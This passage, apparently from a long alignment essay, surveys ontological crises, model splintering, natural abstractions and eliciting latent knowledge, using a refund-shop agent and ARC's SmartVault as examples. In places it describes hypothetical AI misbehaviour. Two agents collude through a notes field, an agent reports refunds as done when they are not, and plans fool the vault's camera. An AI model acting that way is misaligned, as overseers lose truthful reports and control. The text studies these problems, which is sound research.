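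The paper's formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the two sensor terms. This must be a mistake, because A₀ and A₁ produce readings, while φ and φ⁻¹ translate only states. The version above follows de Blanc's written explanation instead.

### Four squares become five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it pushes against an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

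De Blanc searched for φ with a simple program that starts from random values and keeps changes that improve the score. The best of ten runs gave this matrix:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends match the ends, and the new middle square is about equally likely to be old square 2 or old square 3.

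If the agent's goal was to stand at the right end, the old utilities were 0, 0, 0, 1, and the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The agent still values only the right end, which is the result de Blanc considers most plausible. This is largely due to the sensor terms, because only one square in each model produces the reading "right end", and matching new square 5 with any other old square would predict the wrong reading.

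The moves match less closely. Moving right from new square 2 always leads to new square 3. To predict this move through the old model, we first use φ to map new square 2 to old square 2. Moving right from there leads to old square 3. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ then gives a probability of 0.715 to new square 4 and only 0.283 to new square 3. No choice of φ and φ⁻¹ could remove all such errors, because the corridors have different lengths.

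Now suppose the goal had been to stand on the second square. The old utilities were 0, 1, 0, 0, so the new ones are the second row of the table: 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0. The middle square, which didn't exist in the old model, has about half the utility of the goal square.

The old second square was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, square 2 is one step from the left end and square 3 is two steps from the right end. Both squares have utility in the new model, but not equal amounts. The value of 0.503 for square 3 comes from comparing the structure of the two corridors, not from estimating how much the programmer would like the agent to stand there. It is close to a half because square 3 is equally far from both ends.

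The number still affects what the agent does. The agent can stay in place only at the ends, so after reaching square 2 it has to step off again. In the old model, stepping left or right was equally good because both neighbours were worth 0. With the new utilities, an agent that adds up its utility over time will always step right from square 2 and alternate between squares 2 and 3, although nobody specified that behaviour.

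The refund agent has no reading that identifies "the customer has been repaid", so that goal is more like the second square than the right end. The method might still translate such a goal correctly if the rest of the model's structure determined the answer, but in the corridor that structure doesn't.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors are replaced, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when quantities vary continuously.

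### Ten positions become a hundred

Thomas Colthurst made two objections to the method in 2013. The smaller one is that an agent shouldn't usually need to construct φ from scratch, because the evidence for a new model tends to suggest how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities. In the corridor, if the agent had numbered the squares by walking from the left end, it would have good reason to keep calling the next square the second one. De Blanc's method can't take this into account, because φ depends only on the structure of the models.

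Colthurst's main objection is that the new utility function may not be what the agent, or its designer, wants. Suppose the world is a line with positions 0 to 9, and a position's utility is its number. The agent then learns to divide the same line more finely, into positions 0 to 99. If φ(x) is x/10 rounded down, the new utility rises in steps. Positions 90 to 99 all have utility 9, so an agent that wanted to get as far along the line as possible has no reason to move from 90 to 99. Colthurst would prefer something smooth, such as x/10.

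A reader replied that de Blanc's φ gives probabilities, so the new utility is an average and doesn't have to jump. The corridor supports this, because if the old squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the table makes the new ones worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, and each step to the right is an improvement. But the first and last steps add twice as much utility as the two in the middle, and nobody chose that difference either. Whether the method would produce a smooth function for the hundred positions depends on how the agent moves between them, which Colthurst's example doesn't specify.

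His own proposal is to start with a prior over utility functions, a measure of how suitable each one is before we consider the old goal. The agent then picks the most suitable function that agrees with the old goal on average. In the example, positions 10 to 19 would have to average 1, positions 20 to 29 would average 2, and so on. The function x/10 averages 0.45 too high in each group, but subtracting 0.45 fixes this without affecting any choice.

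The prior expresses *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what utility function to have. Colthurst suggests that a designer might favour functions that:

- give similar values to states that the agent's actions can easily turn into each other;
- treat states alike if the world's dynamics treat them alike;
- can be calculated by a short, fast program.

These preferences don't determine everything. Suppose a designer makes an agent cautious about a resource, so that it prefers a given amount for sure to an even chance of twice as much. If the agent discovers a second resource, its old utility function doesn't specify how cautious it should be with that one. Knowing whether the resources are interchangeable may help, but otherwise the answer has to come from its meta-preferences. Colthurst says no answer is right in advance, and that the agent may surprise a designer who hasn't thought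 about the question.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Sometimes a new ontology reveals cases that the old goal didn't cover. Suppose a diamond maximizer wanted "carbon atoms" and then learned about neutrons. It would find that most carbon nuclei have six neutrons but that carbon-14 has eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds, but it is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. Everything the agent used to believe about carbon is consistent both with defining it as any nucleus with six protons, which includes carbon-14, and with also requiring six neutrons, which excludes it.

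This may not matter much for diamonds, but people face the same kind of question when they ask whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something whose interests matter as a person's do. The concept developed among whole human minds, before we learned that minds have parts. Chimpanzee brains have a similar layout to ours but a smaller frontal cortex. Suppose chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy but can't use language with our kind of grammar. If we redefine "person" in terms of brain areas and abilities, our definition will either include or exclude them, and so settle how much we should care about them.

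As with the dead ancestors, more facts might not settle the question. A procedure that compares only the structure of two models would still produce an answer. It might count a chimpanzee as 0.6 of a person, just as φ counted the middle square as half of the second one, and the 0.6 would look like a technical result.

The technical part of rebinding may be separable from the part that involves values. A rule could first ensure that the goal still covers the clear cases, such as carbon-12 or an ordinary adult, then identify the unclear ones and refer them to people. The agent would still have to find those people in its new model.

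### Goals that splinter

The medical definition of death changed in a similar way. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concept Extrapolation* that before the 20th century, people could define death as the heart stopping. A patient whose heart stopped also became permanently unresponsive, and their brain began to decay, so it made no difference which of these the definition used. Once surgeons could operate on the heart, a patient whose heart stopped could recover. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing patients who had survived.

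They call it *model splintering* when features that used to occur together no longer do, and a concept that relied on the connection no longer applies clearly. *Concept extrapolation* is their term for extending the concept to the new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. They argue that every human concept outside mathematics can splinter, because each refers to a collection of correlated features.

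A mathematical version comes from one of the same researchers, Armstrong, in *Generalised models*, a series of posts that began in 2020. A model consists of some features, the situations in which the model is valid, and probabilities that connect the features. A *refinement* of the model covers at least the same situations and predicts at least as well. A map q takes situations in the refined model back to the old one, usually by leaving out the added detail. A new reward function R* carries over the old one, R, if

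R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every situation e that the old model covered. The refinement *splinters* the reward if several natural choices of R* meet this condition but disagree about new situations, or if there is no natural choice.

Suppose the shop's old model covers only refunds in which the payment function accepts the payment, the bank settles it and the account belongs to the buyer, and the shop rewards every such refund. When the shop refines the model to include refunds with only some of these features, it could continue to reward accepted payments, settled payments or settled payments to the buyer. All three rules reward the 950 refunds that have every feature. Out of all 1,000 refunds, however, the first rule rewards 1,000, the second 970 and the third 950.

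Like de Blanc, Armstrong evaluates a new situation by mapping it to an old one. But de Blanc's φ assigns a value to every new state, whereas q applies only to situations the old model covered. In other situations, the definition can reveal a disagreement but not resolve it. An agent would then do well to ask people what they meant, or to act more cautiously until they answer.

Without the word "natural", the rule "reward every accepted refund except order 612" would also count as a way to carry over the old reward if order 612 was new, so almost every change would count as splintering. Armstrong requires the new reward to have a simple definition, but there is no agreed way to measure simplicity here or to decide how large a disagreement must be to count as splintering.

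The order of the changes also matters. If the shop first applies "accepted" to all 1,000 refunds and only later adds the account holder to its model, "accepted" still has a clear meaning, so the second change doesn't seem to splinter anything. Going directly from the original 950 examples to the full model reveals the ambiguity. An agent should therefore compare each new model with the examples from which it first learned the goal, not just with its previous model.

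In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong said the formalism is so general that one can easily construct toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. Physics offers encouraging cases, such as energy, which had an obvious successor after relativity. Temperature had two successors, one a quantity in physics and the other the feeling of being hot or cold. He expected experiments to do more than theory to show how often human values have a usable successor.

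Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and pits to collect a coin. They put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, then moved it to random places in new levels. A standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, but often ran past it and kept jumping against the far wall. A policy of always heading right collected it in 55.50%.

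The researchers' own agent explored 50 of the new levels without rewards and proposed two candidate goals, roughly "get the coin" and "reach the right". A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued the average of the two goals, without a human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

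The result suggests that a system can notice an ambiguity in its goal and that one answer from a person can do much to resolve it. But the algorithm is proprietary, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The experiment also tests only part of the problem. One critic of model splintering argued that an agent can meet unfamiliar situations without changing the features in its model. Moving a coin creates an unfamiliar situation, but it is a much smaller change than replacing atoms with quantum fields in the agent's model.

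### Concepts that survive any new model

Another approach is to look for concepts that a later model is guaranteed to preserve. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that explains all the connection between X₁ and X₂, so once we know its value, learning X₁ doesn't improve our prediction of X₂. If Alice's model is the old one and Bob's is the new one, we can ask when Bob's latent variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's.

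This holds for every latent variable Bob might use exactly when Alice's latent variable can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so we can determine it from either one, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other.

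The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent variable explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. His variable must therefore determine anything that both of them reveal, including a natural latent. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her variable. A version of the result holds when the conditions are only approximately true.

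This theorem makes precise part of the hope that different learners will share concepts, but it doesn't apply to every crisis. It doesn't cover the two corridor models, because they make different predictions about how many moves it takes to get from one end to the other. Natural latents also don't always exist. If X₁ is the shop's ledger and X₂ is the buyer's bank statement, "repaid" isn't a natural latent, because the ledger alone doesn't show it. Where the theorem applies, it guarantees that a translation exists, but someone still has to find it.

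We also need a standard for judging whether a translated goal is still the same goal. Abel and Ho (2026) offer one in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, although they write about goals in general, not ontological crises. They distinguish a goal's form, such as the numbers in a reward function, from its meaning, which they suggest is the order in which it ranks possible ways of behaving, so two different sets of numbers can express the same goal. A goal can also keep its meaning when the world model changes. For example, a driver who leaves bike paths out of a mental map of a town will still rank the routes in the same order.

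By this standard, the goal "second square" can't be carried over once the agent discovers the fifth square. Suppose we judge two plans by where they end. The first is to go to the left end and take two steps right, and the second is to go to the right end and take two steps left. In the old corridor, the first plan ends on square 3 and fails, while the second ends on square 2 and succeeds. In the new corridor, both end on the middle square, so any utility function over the five squares gives them the same score and can't preserve the old ranking.

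## Whether a capable AI can do the translating itself

In the methods described so far, people supply the translation between a system's ontology and their own, or at least write the procedure that finds it. But a language model can already explain in plain English why a payment to a closed account doesn't repay anyone. Perhaps a capable AI could work out the whole translation, so that people would only have to say what they want.

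### The translation argument

In 2020, Wentworth argued that this will probably happen eventually but is harder to set up than it sounds. The argument has five steps:

1. Computing power and information keep getting cheaper. In the limit, software would have a perfect model of the physical world, down to the last molecule, and could run any calculation on it.
2. Something else would then limit what people could do with the software. They would need a way to tell it what they want, so the interface would become the constraint.
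3. People want things like healthy cats and oak trees. A model of molecules has no such categories and predicts better without them. It could predict how the air vibrates when someone says "cat" without connecting the vibrations to the cells and organs of a cat.
4. Someone or something therefore has to translate what people want into the model's terms. Wentworth considers this the central problem of alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want.
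5. An explanation of how to translate is itself in human terms, so someone has to translate that too.

Wentworth compares the task to getting a message from English into Korean, and considers five ways of doing it:

| Who translates | In the comparison | Wentworth's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People, by hand | Translate every sentence yourself | It takes a lot of work and invites mistakes. Even a modern programming language has no notion of an oak tree. |
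| People with better tools | Use a dictionary and a grammar checker | The tools need a formal definition of "tree" in low-level terms, and anyone who had one could probably find an easier method. |
| A system that learns from examples | Point at a tree and say "tree" | The Korean speakers don't know they are supposed to be learning a language. |
| A system that learns from rewards | Pay people whenever they translate correctly | Someone has to recognise a correct translation. |
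| The AI itself | Ask the Korean speakers to learn English | Someone has to translate the request. |

Examples are consistent with several rules, as the labelled pictures of diamonds were, and the learning algorithm determines which one the AI learns. In effect, the algorithm specifies how to translate, although nobody designed it to capture what people mean by a good translation.

Rewards leave more room for tricks. One group of people could translate English into Korean and another could translate it back, with both paid if the result matches the original. A commenter imagined the same scheme for AI, in which one system follows instructions in a game, a second reports what happened, and both are rewarded if the report matches the instructions. The commenter worried that the first system would learn to write the instructions somewhere in the game for the second to read back. In the refund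 shop, one agent could type "buyer repaid" in a notes field for another to find.

Letting the AI translate reduces the task to conveying one request, "please learn this language". Once the AI interprets that request correctly, it can learn the rest from ordinary examples. But if the request is conveyed incorrectly, the AI won't use the examples for their intended purpose.

Another commenter asked why a capable AI would think in terms of molecules, when people use many levels of description at once. Wentworth expects that systems with limited computing power will often do the same, but he thinks this makes translation easier only to the extent that the AI's higher-level categories resemble ours.

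### Whether people see the rare mistakes

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, liked the argument but doubted that translation was the central problem. If an AI merely misunderstands an instruction, people will notice it doing something strange and turn it off. An AI optimising for a goal may stop them, and Shah thought Wentworth's account left this out.

Wentworth replied that optimisation is enough to make a powerful system dangerous but isn't necessary. A confusing control panel in a nuclear missile silo is dangerous even though it has no goals. An AI would be dangerous in the same way if it could make huge, permanent changes before anyone could step in and it surprised its users as often as AI did at the time.

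Shah's answer was to build systems that act slowly and reversibly. Engineers would still have to translate "slowly" and "reversibly", but that might be much easier than translating everything people care about. He estimated that this approach would remove about 95% of the problems. Wentworth objected that an AI slow enough for a person to double-check would be too expensive for many uses, and that people might fail to stop a harmful plan because they didn't understand it. He also expected that solving 95% of the problems would bring less than 10% of the value, and perhaps less than 1%, because so much of both the value and the risk depends on the rare cases.

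Shah then suggested improving the translation in rounds. People could use a system that was 95% right to help design one that was 99% right, and so on. They would give each system tasks they could check quickly, and check less as they gained confidence in it.

Wentworth compared this to using a 95% accurate dictionary to ask a Korean-speaking friend for help. "What should I say if I want to convey this?" and "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" usually get the same answer. If the dictionary turns one question into the other, nobody will notice until the answers differ, and checking the dictionary won't reveal the mistake. More generally, if some data determine an answer only to within 5%, processing the same data more cleverly won't reduce the error, so the correction has to come from another source.

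For Shah, that source is experience. People can try the system, see whether it did what they wanted, and unplug it if it didn't. Wentworth answered that experience is least informative about rare failures. For example, if an agent makes a mistake once in 10,000 refunds, a trial of 1,000 refunds will miss it about 90% of the time. Wentworth also thought the rounds might bring less and less improvement, from 95% to 96% and then 96.5%. Shah's intuition was that they wouldn't, though he said he had no good argument for it.

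Shah and Wentworth agree that a mostly correct translation is achievable, but disagree about how much of the value and danger lies in the remaining cases, and whether people would learn of those cases in time to act. The refund agent, which is right 95% of the time, favours Shah's view because a mistake costs $40 and customers who haven't been paid tend to complain, which supplies the information missing from the ledger. Wentworth's worry becomes more serious as the worst harm an agent can do before anyone checks increases. If the same agent could also empty the shop's bank account, an error rate of one in 10,000 would matter a great deal.

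### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Today's language models don't fit the third step of the translation argument. They have limited computing power and learn mainly from text that people wrote, so human categories improve their predictions. A model with no concept of repayment would be bad at predicting the next sentence of a customer's complaint.

Wentworth also has a more general reason to hope that an AI's categories will resemble ours. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides the *natural abstraction hypothesis* into three claims:

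- Many kinds of minds that develop in our world will arrive at roughly the same abstractions.
- These are mostly the abstractions that people use.
- They consist mainly of information that is relevant far away from its source.

The third claim rests on a theorem about worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. In such worlds, most information gets lost in noise as it spreads, and only information passed along without loss still matters far away. For example, a water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation.

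The way children learn gives the hypothesis some informal support. By Wentworth's estimate, a learner that had to choose among all possible ways of classifying images as "apple" or "not apple" would need about 2 to the power of a million examples. Babies need one or two, so they must already favour certain kinds of concept. But a system could perform well without natural concepts, for example by scrambling its inputs, working on what looks like noise and unscrambling the result. Wentworth therefore expects natural abstractions to come from whatever makes training or evolution favour robust solutions.

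A much more powerful model might still use very different concepts. In an online discussion, one participant imagined a model that describes the world as quantum fields and learns to predict a philosopher's judgements. It might be predicting the philosopher's beliefs, the sound waves in the room, or the memory of the computer that holds the philosopher's books. All three give the right answers during training, but they give different answers once the philosopher has left.

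Another participant replied that a model trained on so much English needs a good translation from its own terms into English, and that a preference for simplicity should make those terms more like an English speaker's. Engineers also test models on data they kept out of training. The first participant objected that these data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same coincidences, so a model that was really predicting sound waves would pass the test.

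### Evidence from networks that see and networks that read

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent data more similarly as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. Their main test used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly to it. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. More capable language models matched the vision models better.

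In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models. They showed that larger networks can score higher by chance, because wide layers create spurious similarity and deep networks offer more layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled which captions went with which images and counted only similarity above the level in the shuffled data. The number of shared neighbours still rose with the language model's ability (a correlation of about 0.85), but for a standard measure that compares the arrangement of all the items at once, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45.

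The agreement on neighbours is also coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the share of neighbours that matched fell from 13.5% among 1,024 items to 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pair one car with another because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Two vision models, or two language models, kept agreeing as the collection grew.

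Two later papers examine what kind of agreement remains. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models agree better about which items are related, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection, but that this trend weakens when the comparison also includes distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the studies conflict because their tests differ in strictness. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, which accounts for at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. When Shi and colleagues applied the first paper's whole-collection test, about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so that test mostly repeats the local one. They also show that correcting for chance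 can remove a trend, and conclude that whether the whole arrangement converges is still an open question.

The strict tests matter more for a mapping. A system could group all 1,000 of the shop's refunds together, as people would, and still not separate the 20 that went to the wrong person.

### Evidence from comparisons with people

There is some evidence that networks agree with people as well as with one another. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects. It reduced each model's pattern of similarities to 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Human raters found 4% of the most widely shared dimensions uninterpretable, compared with 78% of the least shared. The shared dimensions mostly grouped objects by what they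 were, such as animals or food, rather than by colour or texture.

The researchers then used the dimensions to predict which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out. Predictions from the more widely shared half of a model's dimensions were right 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Because people don't always agree with one another, there is a limit to how accurate such predictions can be. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts that ceiling at about 68%, so the shared half covers only about a quarter of the gap between guessing and the ceiling. Mahner and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete". They also note that their models were mostly built for tasks that people find useful, which could explain some of the resemblance.

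*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compares how 77 language models and people judge the similarity of 128 concepts, such as "lion", "banjo" and "car". Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two concepts was more like a third. The researchers turned each model's answers into a map of the concepts and compared it with a map based on 4.7 million human judgements. Models trained to follow instructions matched people more closely, but a model's size made little difference. Greater size alone therefore doesn't produce human-like categories, at least among the models tested, which had up to 42 billion parameters.

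*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items that psychologists had used to study 34 human categories. When the researchers grouped the items by the models' internal representations, the groups matched the human categories with a score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models did much worse at matching human ratings of how typical an item is of its category, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, the correlation with those ratings was below 0.2.

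This is a concern because mappings often fail on untypical cases. Store credit is less typical than a bank transfer, roughly as a penguin is a less typical bird than a robin. However, the typicality test only measured how similar a model's representations of two words were, and a model that does badly on it might still answer a direct question correctly. The researchers also needed access to the models' internals, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

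The two studies of language models provide little evidence about whether nature determines our categories, because these models learn from what people write. Systems that don't learn from people are a better test. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that human games don't have. Four of the world's top grandmasters improved after studying examples of AlphaZero's concepts. A capable system can therefore develop categories that people lack, and people can learn at least some of them. If future agents learn more from trial and error and less from human text, their categories may differ more from ours.

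"Repaid" differs from all these examples because it depends on laws and agreements. The argument about information that survives over long distances gives little reason to expect an AI to discover such a category by itself. Language models have this category because people write about repayment so often.

### A guarantee that extends itself

Even if a system contains the right category, engineers need a way to find it that also works where they can't check the answers. One group of alignment researchers asked what would follow if an automatic method could do this. In their set-up, a predictor forecasts what some sensors will record, and a reporter uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. The method receives correct answers for a set of easy cases and has to produce a reporter that meets two requirements:

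- It never says yes when the true answer is no, although it may say no when the true answer is yes.
- It says yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Together, these allow engineers to apply the method repeatedly. Let E₀ be the easy cases and B₀ the ones among them where the answer is yes. The method finds a reporter that answers yes in a set of cases B₁, at least one of which is outside E₀. Since B₀ and B₁ contain no mistakes, neither does their union. Engineers can therefore add the new cases to E₀, train another predictor on the larger set and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor that calculates what the next reporter needs, the process can stop only when it has answered every case correctly. The researchers don't prove that the process would reach that point.

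They find this result suspicious because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its own mirror image. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve, because a body made of mirror-image molecules couldn't use any food on Earth. An owner who didn't know this might call the dog healthy. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. The training answers contain nothing about why people want dogs or diamonds, so the researchers ask where the method could have learned to treat the two differently. They suspect that no such method exists but have no proof.

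Several readers thought the question had changed during the argument. Unlike the easy cases, the mirror-image dog may have no clear answer, and a reporter could say "ambiguous". An AI could then choose plans that leave the diamond unambiguously safe, without settling every odd case. Another reader pointed out that the argument depends on engineers always being able to find a suitable predictor, even for cases where the question has no settled meaning, so anyone who doubts this already has a reason to reject the conclusion.

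The researchers replied that recognising an ambiguous case also requires knowing what people value. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless and mirroring it is fatal, but all three are simple geometric operations. This seems right, though it doesn't rule out a cautious reporter that stops too early. The shop could use one that reports "repaid" only when the bank has settled the payment and confirmed that the account is in the buyer's name alone. It would leave payments to a divorced couple's joint account for the staff to decide.

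The first requirement is also too strict to expect a trained system to meet. If each round had a 1% chance of letting in a wrong case, there would be about a 60% chance of completing 50 rounds without letting one in, and later rounds would be trained on any that got in.

Language models suggest an answer to the puzzle about values. Even if the labelled answers contain nothing about what people value, the model's other training data contain a great deal about it, including what people want from their dogs. The reporter can then use this information, though nothing guarantees that it will.

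### Having a category and acting on it

A language model can also explain what "please learn this language" means, so the last step of the translation argument no longer blocks understanding. The remaining difficulty is getting the model to act on what it understands, which is part of the pointers problem. Developers do this mostly with examples and rewards, the methods that Wentworth doubted. A model with human categories learns more from each example, but it also has more categories that could fit, which may include both "the customer is repaid" and "the manager will believe the customer is repaid".

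We can learn something about which category training has reached by testing the model in situations that look different from its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports such tests on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training it to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on this test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

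When the researchers instead trained the model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved, but its behaviour in separate audits did not. Wentworth would expect this from training on examples, since the model could have learned a rule that covered only that kind of case. The results of the advice training are more encouraging, because they suggest that the model used some of the same categories to judge other people's choices and to make its own, and that training could strengthen this connection.

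Anthropic's wider experience has been less encouraging. In December, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues, who showed only that some training can carry over to very different situations. Developers can't yet assume that an agent that acts on a category in the situations they tested will do so everywhere.

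The shop could run a similar test. It could train its agent on card refunds until the agent always waits for the bank's final notice before telling customers they have their money back. Then it could ask the agent to make a refund to a gift card, where no bank is involved but the credit can still fail to arrive. If the agent reports success as soon as the gift-card system accepts the request, it has learned only a rule about bank notices, even if it can explain well what being repaid means.

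## Asking a system what its actions amount to

An agent handling a shop's refunds may report success as soon as a gift-card system accepts its request, even though its world model predicts that the credit won't arrive. The shop could then find the failed refunds without writing a better mapping, by asking the agent whether each customer has the money back, as long as the agent answers from its world model. Getting such answers, even when nobody can check them, is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

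A solution would spare people much of the work of specifying how actions map to outcomes. They could ask in ordinary words about the outcomes they value, and the system, with its better model of the world, would translate. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's December 2021 announcement of this research, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

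### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. The devices are too complicated for people to operate well, so an AI operates them. The main part of this AI is the *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest.

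People can't follow most of the action sequences, so they judge only the video. A search through thousands of sequences might find one that replaces the diamond with a fake or feeds the camera a false picture, and it would score as well as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. A capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

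Engineers could instead use what the predictor has already computed. Suppose a thief blocks the camera with a screen showing the diamond still in the vault. To predict correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond, the predictor has to account for the screen somewhere in its calculations. Engineers could add a *reporter* that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" If the reporter answers no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

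Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers, such as whether someone has swapped the diamond for glass. The question of whether a diamond that an AI assembled atom by atom is still "the same diamond" might not qualify.

### Direct translators and human simulators

The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases that people understand. People could watch a weak AI operate the vault and label what happened, and engineers could hope the reporter keeps answering correctly when a stronger AI takes over.

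To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities for their values. The predictor's net has a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is there. A person's net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

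A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It searches the positions for the diamond, then checks which of the person's options covers that position. If the diamond is inside the robber's pack, the translator sets the person's variable to "in a robber's pack". If the diamond is very far away, it sets the variable to "out of the country". It then answers questions using the person's variables.

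A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video, including its predicted part, from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw these would conclude and answers with that. It therefore fills in the person's variables with what the person would believe, whereas the direct translator uses what the person should believe.

| What happens | Predicted video | Direct translator: "Is the diamond in the vault?" | Human simulator |
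|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | diamond | yes | yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | empty stand | no | no |
| The robber puts up a screen, then takes the diamond | diamond | no | yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the top two rows, both reporters answer every question correctly and have the same training error, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Mistakes in the data favour the human simulator. If a thief fools the people who label a video, the human simulator reproduces their wrong answer and is marked correct, while the direct translator is marked wrong for giving the right answer.

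For a refund, a direct translator would trace the $40 to an account, use the agent's world model to determine who controls it, and answer "with the buyer", "with a stranger" or "back with the shop". A human simulator would answer "with the buyer" whenever staff would conclude this from the ledger. The two agree on all 950 good refunds.

A reporter could learn to imitate human reasoning even if it is trained just to answer questions about a diamond. A predictor that has to forecast what people do already needs a model of how they think, and the reporter could reuse that model. This applies especially to language models.

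### Why better data may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter. The situation must be consistent but can be unlikely, because they want a method that works whatever the predictor learns.

The builder's first improvement is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator uses flaw 9, and an observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer, but one that simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws will get every training case right. It will still miss an attack that depends on a fact about transistors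 that no person knows.

The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people more science, so that they can recognise and label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest and work well. Even then, gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by making many small adjustments, may acquire knowledge using less computing power than any process that people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why. If the assistants can't keep up with the predictor using the same computing power, the predictor will contain knowledge that even the best-informed labeller lacks.

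To close that gap, the builder could have people adopt the world model that predicts best, however it was found. But that model may lack familiar variables such as "diamond" and "robber", which the builder hopes it will keep while adding detail about transistors. If there is such an ontology mismatch, people could use the model to forecast every frame of the video and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the vault.

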